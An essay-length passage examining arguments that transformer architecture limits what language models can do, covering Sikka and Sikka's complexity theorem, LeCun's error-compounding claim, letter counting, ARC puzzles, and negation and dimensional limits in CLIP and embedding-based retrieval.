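*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, July 2025) uses computational complexity to argue that there are limits to what AI agents can do. Agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Whatever a prompt asks for, a transformer performs about $N^2 d$ operations on it, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $d$ is the length of the model's vectors. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, always performed about 109 billion operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka argue that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model can't carry it out correctly. Their theorem states that for tasks of complexity $n^3$ or higher, where $n$ is less than $N$, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

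The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems that can be solved in a given amount of time can't be solved in much less. The three main examples are listing every string of a given length, multiplying matrices, and checking that a route through several cities is the shortest.

The main problem is that $N^2 d$ is the work for one token, and a model writes many tokens in an answer. hwayne made this objection in a forum thread that yonkeltron started, comparing the argument to the claim that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. To list all 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones, a model runs at least once for each token it writes, so its total work grows with the length of the list. Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model can't say how many such strings there are, but finding the answer, $2^{10}$, takes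 only a short calculation.

The matrix example fails even for a single pass. Two 100-by-100 matrices have 20,000 entries between them, so a prompt that contains them has at least 20,000 tokens. The standard method needs a million multiplications, while $N^2$ is at least 400 million before multiplying by $d$. A single pass is limited by how many operations must happen one after another rather than by the total number, and the entries of a matrix product can all be computed in parallel.

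Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in less than $n^3$ time in the late 1960s, so the example is also wrong to require $n^3$ as the minimum. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had expected that proving the exponent must be above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving that P differs from NP, one of the most famous open problems in computer science. The time hierarchy theorem shows that hard problems exist, but it can't establish that a particular task is one of them. That takes a separate proof, which is usually very difficult to find.

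Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent can't check another's work, because checking a task of complexity $n^3$ would generally take at least $n^3$ operations. As hwayne replied, checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. To check a claimed matrix product $AB=C$, one can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $n^2$ operations, and a few repetitions will almost certainly expose any error.

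Their travelling salesperson example is better, because it's hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. They calculate that comparing every route through 20 cities means checking about $10^{17}$ routes. But an exact method that saves and reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities needs only about 400 million steps, and an agent that can run code could implement it and use the result. For several hundred cities, that method would also take far too long, but this would be true for any person or program using it, so the obstacle isn't specific to language models.

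Sikka and Sikka's intuition is that reasoning models don't escape their theorem. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity. But Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a polynomial number of these limited steps can together solve any problem in P. Their other reason is that models' token budgets are too small for many complex tasks. This is a reasonable practical concern, but the budget depends on cost, memory and the developer's choices, and doesn't follow from the theorem.

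Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* also objects that the theorem leaves out real agents' ability to call solvers and run programs. The article accepts the theorem for a model without tools and mostly blames the people who popularised it for dropping its assumptions. Landymore's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, does go well beyond the paper. But Sikka and Sikka included agents in the theorem itself, so the popularisers weren't the first to extend it to them. Sikka and Sikka also acknowledge that several models working together can achieve more than one, and that other researchers are combining language models with more rigorous systems. Both concessions are hard to reconcile with a theorem about every agent built on a language model.

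### From a theorem to a forecast

Sikka and Sikka wrongly applied a limit on one forward pass to systems that make many passes and can use tools. Forecasts based on sounder theorems can also fail, for reasons involving length, worst cases and exactness.

The parity and TC⁰ results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Hahn stressed that for any maximum input length, some transformer can compute parity perfectly, though it may need more layers, heads or larger weights as that maximum rises. The proofs don't specify the length at which a model with, say, 80 layers must start to fail. Hahn therefore wrote that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence" about real systems. Hahn also suggests that transformers do so well on ordinary language partly because people, too, struggle with deeply nested sentences and rarely produce them.

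A theorem about the worst case can be true of a system that almost never fails. According to Web Directions, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable, counting any failure to reproduce a computable function as a hallucination. In a diagonal argument, they list all the possible models and define a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, but one error among infinitely many questions is enough to satisfy the theorem. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that such errors can be so rare that they hardly matter, and that the fact that some errors are inevitable doesn't explain the ones users see.

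Exactness matters more for some tasks than for others. A formula that begins "true or" is true whatever follows, so a model that can't handle deep nesting would still get many formulas right. Evaluating formulas is believed to lie outside TC⁰, but that would mean only that no fixed-depth circuit gets all of them right. Parity can't be approximated in this way, because someone who has read 999 of 1,000 random binary digits still knows nothing about whether the total number of 1s is odd or even.

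Some systems come close to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Suppose a company uses a language model to label insurance claims "covered" or "not covered" under long policies full of exceptions to exceptions, and requires the label as the first and only token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, post-training cannot make a model of fixed size and limited precision reliable on such policies at every depth of nesting. The company could avoid this limit without changing the network by letting the model work through the exceptions in writing before it gives the label.

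## Which other predicted limits gave way?

Quanta Magazine's forecast about "not" was one of several based on how language models work. Critics also argued that errors must build up with every token, and that models can't carry out many steps that each depend on the last, count the letters in a word, or solve puzzles unlike those in their training data. Each argument starts from a real feature of the design, but a later step is wrong.

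### Do errors build up with every token?

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are doomed because they are autoregressive, meaning that they write each token on the basis of the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

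$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

Asher and Bhar's argument about long chains of reasoning depends on the same arithmetic. If $e$ is 0.01, the probability that an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct is about one in 23,000.

LeCun accepted that training could make $e$ smaller but held that it could not eliminate the problem, in posts preserved on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. A year later, in his slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things these models are not good for.

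The formula assumes that every token has the same risk of error, whatever came before it, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. LeCun conceded to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The second assumption holds if every token has to be right, because nothing written later can repair a mistake. But if only the final answer matters, a model can write something false and then correct it, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*.

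Even with both assumptions in place, the formula sets no maximum length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with success rate $s$ when it gets each step right with probability $p$:

$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 |
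| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would make errors ten times rarer and let it complete tasks ten times as long, though its score on a test of short questions would hardly change.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

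So these models did worse than LeCun's formula would predict from their accuracy on the first step. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation to make some of the earlier totals wrong. The more wrong totals a model saw, the more often it got the next addition wrong, even though the researchers scored each addition separately from whether its starting total was right. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. This is probably because a network trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

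This effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used written reasoning: they were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to do the task correctly instead of continuing the pattern. They also note that the system deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn. Telling models without this training to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

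Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176, each with at least 80 percent accuracy. If any single error would have made the final sum wrong, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is an easy case, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't have to complete each step before starting the next.

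METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on more realistic tasks. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose such a task took 100,000 tokens and any error caused failure. A model could then succeed half the time only if it made less than one error per 144,000 tokens. More likely, agents make many errors and fix most of them, for example by running a program, reading the error message and editing the code.

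The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Equal multiples of time also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models may also do better on benchmark tasks than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80 percent success. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These corrections matter for forecasts about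 AI at work, but none of them supports a formula on which answers of a few thousand tokens should almost always fail.

The argument therefore failed because of its assumptions, not its algebra, a distinction that *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) also draws. Errors became much rarer and models learned to recover from them, while still writing one token after another, the feature LeCun had blamed. LeCun has not withdrawn the claim. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun again declared such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025 and recommended a design that predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

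### Can models carry out many dependent steps?

LeCun's slides cite a more formal version of the argument. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, considered tasks that apply the same operation again and again, each time to the previous result. Long multiplication is a familiar example of a task with many dependent steps, since one wrong digit in a partial product spoils everything that uses it. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a model makes a mistake on a correct input, $c$ the greatest chance that it gets back to the correct result from a wrong one, and $s_n$ the probability that it is right after $n$ steps. Then

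$$s_n\le(1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c$$

The bound comes from adding two cases: the model was right and stayed right, or it was wrong and recovered. When $c=0$, it reduces to LeCun's formula. When $c$ is above zero, the bound does not fall to zero as the task gets longer but levels off at $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With an error rate of 1 percent, the result depends heavily on $c$:

| Chance of recovering at each step | Highest possible accuracy on very long tasks |
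|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01% | about 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 9% | 90% |

Dziri and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that $c$ is far smaller than $\epsilon$, because they had in mind a model that reaches the right result by luck. A correct addition applied to a wrong partial product will almost never give the right total. But a model that rereads its work can return to the faulty line and redo it, and then $c$ measures how well the model checks its work. Their theorem holds for a model that never revises earlier steps, but the prediction that transformers must fail on large problems also assumed that transformers would never revise theirs.

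Models of the time did handle errors earlier in their answers poorly. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two factors. In 1,234 × 5,678, it must be 2, because 4 × 8 is 32. The earlier digits of the answer should make no difference, but models such as Mistral-7B predicted the last digit more accurately and confidently when those digits were correct. This resembles the effect of wrong totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The models' internal states therefore differed between right and wrong answers, so they contained some information that training could use to teach correction.

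*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, renewed the argument, this time against models trained to reason in writing. It tested them on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed on longer ones, and the paper concluded that their reasoning was partly an illusion.

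However, a small, constant error rate would produce the same pattern. A tower of $k$ discs takes at least $2^k-1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and never corrects itself, would solve 7 discs (127 moves) 88 percent of the time, 10 discs (1,023 moves) 36 percent and 12 discs (4,095 moves) less than 2 percent. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, although the model's accuracy on each move never changes. Sinha and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They point out that the models must have had the correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before failing.

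Other critics objected to the test itself. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the test's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan described the collapse as an "agentic gap" because the test did not let the models use tools. A short program can print every move for any number of discs, and a model that writes this program shows that it understands the puzzle at least as well as one that lists 1,023 moves itself. The Apple result was still useful to anyone who needed a model to carry out a thousand steps without a program, which the models of 2025 often couldn't do.

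By 2026 models were succeeding at much harder work with many dependent steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. A single false step can invalidate a proof, so these results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to combine steps. They don't show how often the same models would get a 20-digit multiplication right without a calculator.

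The theoretical argument still has defenders. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives how fast the quality of generated text must decline, again assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if the goal is to match a reference text closely, but it fits poorly with mathematics or programming, where a wrong first attempt does no harm once the model has replaced it.

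### Can models count letters they never see?

In 2024 people often mocked chatbots for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation was tokenisation, because the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as letters. Many people concluded that no model of this kind could count letters. The claim circulated mostly as a general observation, so it has no single date or author.

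A language model doesn't see the letters in its tokens, but it can still learn how words are spelled. Dictionaries, rhymes, spelling lessons and misprints all contain information about spelling, and a network can learn from them that "berry" contains two r's, much as it learns that Madrid is in Spain. The model has to remember spellings rather than read them, so rare words and invented names should cause more trouble than "strawberry", because the training text contains less about them.

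Counting is a separate difficulty. The model has to recall each letter, compare it with "r" and update a total, much like Sinha and colleagues' running sum. Models that had to answer immediately could not reliably handle more than six numbers in that task, and "strawberry" has ten letters. If a model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter usually becomes its own token. The model can then keep a running count in writing, as it can for parity, so spelling the word out gets around both difficulties. A model that can run code can count the letters even more easily, as long as it copies the word correctly.

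Reasoning models have answered the strawberry question correctly since late 2024, but this is weak evidence that they can count letters, because the answer is now all over the internet and a model may have memorised it. A better test would use unfamiliar words and compare the model's immediate answers with those it gives after spelling each word out. Tokenisation still causes errors, and in 2025 Sinha and colleagues used short English words and two-digit numbers in their experiment to minimise them. The predicted limit on letter counting therefore no longer holds for deployed models, but tokenisation can still explain why an immediate answer is wrong.

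### Can models solve puzzles unlike any they have seen?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a new rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a system can't succeed by remembering answers. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data, so larger ones would still fail when a task required a new rule. In 2024 he helped launch the ARC Prize, a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes, partly to draw attention to this weakness. The evidence at the time supported his argument, since GPT-4o solved only about 5 percent of the puzzles.

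In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing, scored 75.7 percent on the original puzzles and 87.5 percent with far more computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, which earlier GPT models could not do. He suggested that it did so by searching through possible chains of thought, guided by a network that judged them. He therefore kept his original claim about language models on their own and treated o3 as something new.

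AI systems later did well on the contest's harder puzzles too. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026, according to Faisal. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored below 1 percent at launch. The table shows some results from later in 2026.

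| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the context window. In the standard setup, higher reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6 percent at medium to 62.7 percent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98 percent at every level from medium up, and the runs cost less because the model didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

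Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the result to the surrounding software, or harness. The 37-point gap does show how much the software matters, but the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no rules or hints. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, which a person playing the game would do automatically. OpenAI had found the same effect in July, when retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. Even the lower scores in the standard setup are far above what one would expect from Chollet's original argument.

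An open model on modest hardware also succeeded. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without internet access. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents wrote and tested programs that transformed the grids, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, agents tried short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on the one for ARC-AGI-3, where it ran the games for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so the agents held what they learned about a new game in their context and files.

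A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and Chollet was right that fixed weights can't store a rule the model has just encountered. His argument seems to have failed because the model can write the rule down, test it and use it as input for later passes. The weights then need to supply only a general method for finding rules, which training can teach.

A smaller experiment involved no language at all. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde spent an hour and a half training a small transformer from scratch on only ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. A transformer can therefore learn new rules from very few examples if training continues during the test, though this method alone scores far below the best systems.

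ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, now treats ARC-AGI-2 as essentially solved. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so greater efficiency no longer distinguishes people from machines, at least on that test.

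### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

Some sceptics reply that these successes don't refute their arguments, because a model that reasons at length, searches and runs programs is a different kind of system. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and variables. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic models of the world.

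This has some merit. Frieder's agents solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by writing programs, which are symbolic in Marcus's sense. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Combined with the best neural system of 2025, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, more than either achieved alone. The narrow claim about immediate answers has also held up well, since the models that could add only six numbers without written reasoning were among the largest of their time.

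Marcus also predicted in his September post that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended work, and this has held up well so far. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's November tests designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But this weakness is easier to explain by training than by architecture, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result.

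The reply is weaker on where the symbols come from. In Frieder's system, a language model writes the programs and a separate computer runs them, whereas Astra's rules and shorthand were the model's own output. Marcus complains that outsiders don't know how Astra works, and because OpenAI has not published its design, they can't tell whether it contains a separate symbolic component. People can check open models such as Qwen3, whose reasoning versions still predict one token at a time. Reinforcement learning changed these models' weights without adding a symbolic module, so if autoregressive prediction was the fatal flaw, they should have it too.

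Not every critic can exclude tools after the fact. LeCun's 2024 slides listed tool use among the things language models do badly, so a model that uses tools well counts against that forecast. Excluding tools would be fairer when judging a claim that was about unaided models from the start.

If "language model" means a network that answers at once, with no written reasoning, memory or tools, then much of what the sceptics said about it was right. But that definition makes the claim safer by removing most of its value as a forecast. People who heard in 2023 that language models could never reason reliably wanted to know what later products would do. They couldn't learn that from a claim about the network alone, because developers were free to let it write out its reasoning before answering. The theory of chain of thought had already shown that doing so makes a large difference. To forecast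 what a deployed model could do, a sceptic would also have had to argue that developers wouldn't add written reasoning, memory or tools, or that adding them wouldn't help.

We can't use these four cases to estimate how often architectural arguments fail, because they are well known partly for having failed. Predictions that come true get less attention, since it is rarely news that a model still can't do something. Suppose researchers made 100 such predictions and ten turned out wrong. If people remember half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will remember about five of each, and such predictions will seem to be wrong about half the time. Estimating the real failure rate would require a list of predictions recorded before the results were known, with the type of system, the conditions and the deadline specified.

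## Where does architecture still predict what models do?

Several limits predicted from architecture still affect widely used products. They are easiest to find in systems that have only one pass or one vector to work with and can't write out intermediate steps. For example, image search and document search often handle negation much worse than chat models do.

### Negation in image search

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector. Both vectors are scaled to length one, and their dot product measures how well the image and caption match. A search engine can compute the vectors for millions of images in advance, so each query requires only one new vector. But the whole meaning of the query has to fit into that vector, and the text network computes it without access to the images.

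*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption for an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the correct caption said what the image included, but only 3 percent when it said what the image did not include, where guessing would give 25 percent. Versions with up to seven times as many weights did no better. CLIP's vectors for captions with and without "not" largely overlapped.

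The training data is one likely cause. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a finding that at most 0.7 percent of training captions contain a negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) adds that CLIP rarely has to tell "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass" in the same training batch, so ignoring "not" has little effect on its training loss.

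Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, blame the geometry instead. They require the vector for "not x" to be less similar to the vector for x than to that of any other text. From this and their other conditions, they derive that it must point in exactly the opposite direction, so $t(\neg x)=-t(x)$. They also require "not a dog" and "not a car" to be more similar than "dog" and "car", since most things are neither. But reversing both vectors leaves their dot product the same:

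$$t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y)=\bigl(-t(x)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(-t(y)\bigr)=t(x)\cdot t(y)$$

The two requirements therefore contradict each other. However, a search engine doesn't need to meet all of Kang and colleagues' conditions. One is that a photo of a dog should match "not a dog" less well than "a cat", although both captions are false. Someone who searches for "a beach with no people" only needs empty beaches to rank first. Suppose beaches and people correspond to perpendicular unit vectors $b$ and $p$, and the query's vector points along $b-p$. An empty beach then scores about 0.71, while a crowded beach and an image with neither both score 0. One vector can therefore express a simple exclusion, at least in this idealised case.

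*SpaceVLM* (2025) goes further than Kang and colleagues, claiming that no amount of fine-tuning data would let a single vector represent negation. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and NegCLIP, a variant trained to be more sensitive to sentence structure, on millions of captions and found that the data helped, but not enough. The table shows accuracy on the four-option test with everyday photographs.

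| Fine-tuning data | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary captions | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Captions with negations | 47.3% | 40.4% |
| Captions with negations, plus multiple-choice training | 54.4% | 56.2% |

Kang and colleagues' own solution compares every word with every part of the image, then uses a small extra network to interpret the results. It scored 48.6 percent on this test, below the best single-vector models, although it needed only about 20,000 training examples.

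The gains in search were smaller. Fine-tuning on captions with negations raised the share of negated searches that returned the right image in the top five from 48.0 to 57.8 percent, but fine-tuning on ordinary captions also raised it, to 54.5 percent. Sammani and colleagues used another model to judge the search results, and it rated the top image correct 43.8 percent of the time after training on negations, compared with 40.3 percent for the original CLIP.

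They also found that a simple classifier could detect negation in a caption from the middle layers of CLIP's text network with at least 99 percent accuracy. Shifting the network's internal vectors in the direction that signals negation raised the share of correct top results on 900 simple queries from 45 to 54 percent, without fine-tuning. Like the base language models that Zhou and colleagues studied, CLIP encodes negation but makes too little use of it.

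So the single vector lets us safely predict that CLIP, as developers usually train it, will fail at negation, though success isn't impossible. A deployed system can avoid much of the problem by passing the top results to a model that examines the image and the query together. Sammani and colleagues considered such models reliable enough to use as judges.

### Negation in document search

Many text search engines work like CLIP. They use a bi-encoder, which turns each document into one vector in advance and each query into another. A cross-encoder processes the query and a document together, so attention can compare their words directly, but it has to run again for every document.

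*NevIR* (2023) introduced a test that compares these designs. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one for each document. A model passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25 percent. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and always fails. In 2023, cross-encoders did slightly better than guessing and every other design did worse. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models.

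| How the model compares query and document | Model | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| One vector each | DPR | 6.5% |
| One vector each | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| One vector each | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| One vector per token | ColBERTv1 | 19.8% |
| Reading them together | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Reading them together | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Reading them together | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
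| Reading them together, with reasoning | o3-mini | 77.3% |

Every model that passed more than half of the items read the texts together, but doing so was not enough by itself. Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model that read them together, passed only 11.4 percent, and RankLlama, a cross-encoder about the same size as GritLM, passed 31.6 percent.

Fine-tuning on NevIR's training examples raised one bi-encoder's score from 11 to about 50 percent and that of the cross-encoder MonoT5-base from 35 to about 71 percent. It also made both models worse at ordinary search, especially the bi-encoder. Van den Elsen and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on a different kind of negation, in queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Only MonoT5-base improved on this kind. Reading the texts together may have helped it, but that was not enough for Mistral-7B, a much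 larger model that also does so.

Search engines can combine the two approaches by using vectors to find a few dozen candidates and a slower model to reorder them, but the slower model can't recover a document that the vector search missed. *E-SENS* (2026) describes another workaround, which splits the query into what the user wants and what they want to exclude, then penalises documents that match the excluded part. This takes more computation and depends on splitting the query correctly.

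### How many sets of documents can one vector retrieve?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a more general limit on single vectors. Suppose a search engine stores $n$ documents as vectors with $d$ entries and must be able to return any set of $k$ of them. Each set needs its own query vector. If the right documents must outscore all the others by at least $2\gamma$, the query vectors for different sets must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many vectors that far apart fit on a sphere. This gives

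$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, returning any pair requires vectors with at least 12 entries, and returning any set of ten requires at least 52. This bound holds for every possible choice of vectors, so no training method can avoid it.

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents about what people like. Each query has the form "Who likes apples?" and has exactly two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the right answers into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best of them placed less than 60 percent of the right answers in the top two results. Given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries together, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly.

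However, the theorem doesn't explain why the models failed. For pairs from 46 documents, the formula requires vectors with only three entries. Weller and colleagues found that 12 entries were enough when they adjusted the vectors directly, while the models they tested used vectors with between 1,024 and 4,096. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also notes that the theory doesn't imply that LIMIT needs long vectors.

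*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows why short vectors work as well as they do. For sets of $k$ documents drawn from $n$, the vector length needed for the largest possible margin grows only in proportion to $k\log n$, so going from a million documents to a trillion roughly doubles it. The paper also shows that this largest margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however long the vectors are. For sets of 100 documents it is about 0.05, so longer vectors could not guarantee a margin of 0.1 for every such set.

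The main obstacle seems to be learning to produce good query vectors. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the document vectors fixed and calculated the best query vector for each query. On nearly all of its 20 datasets, these vectors found at least 95 percent of the right documents, while query vectors from trained networks rarely found more than 50 percent. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned embedding model with 4 billion weights got every training query right but found only 6.8 percent of the right documents for new queries. A fine-tuned model that kept one vector per token found 99.8 percent, probably because it can match "apples" in the query with "apples" in a document.

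Parity follows the same pattern. Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them. Wikum and colleagues used parity to construct a search task that a small network could perform perfectly but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to learn.

Weller and colleagues were therefore right to recommend other designs for queries like these, even though vector length was not what made LIMIT hard. Each alternative has its own drawbacks. Keyword search scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT, but its score on the 46-document version fell by almost 90 percent when the researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms.

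### Inputs longer than those in training

Theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer inputs on some tasks but not others. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pre-training on huge amounts of text removes this difference.

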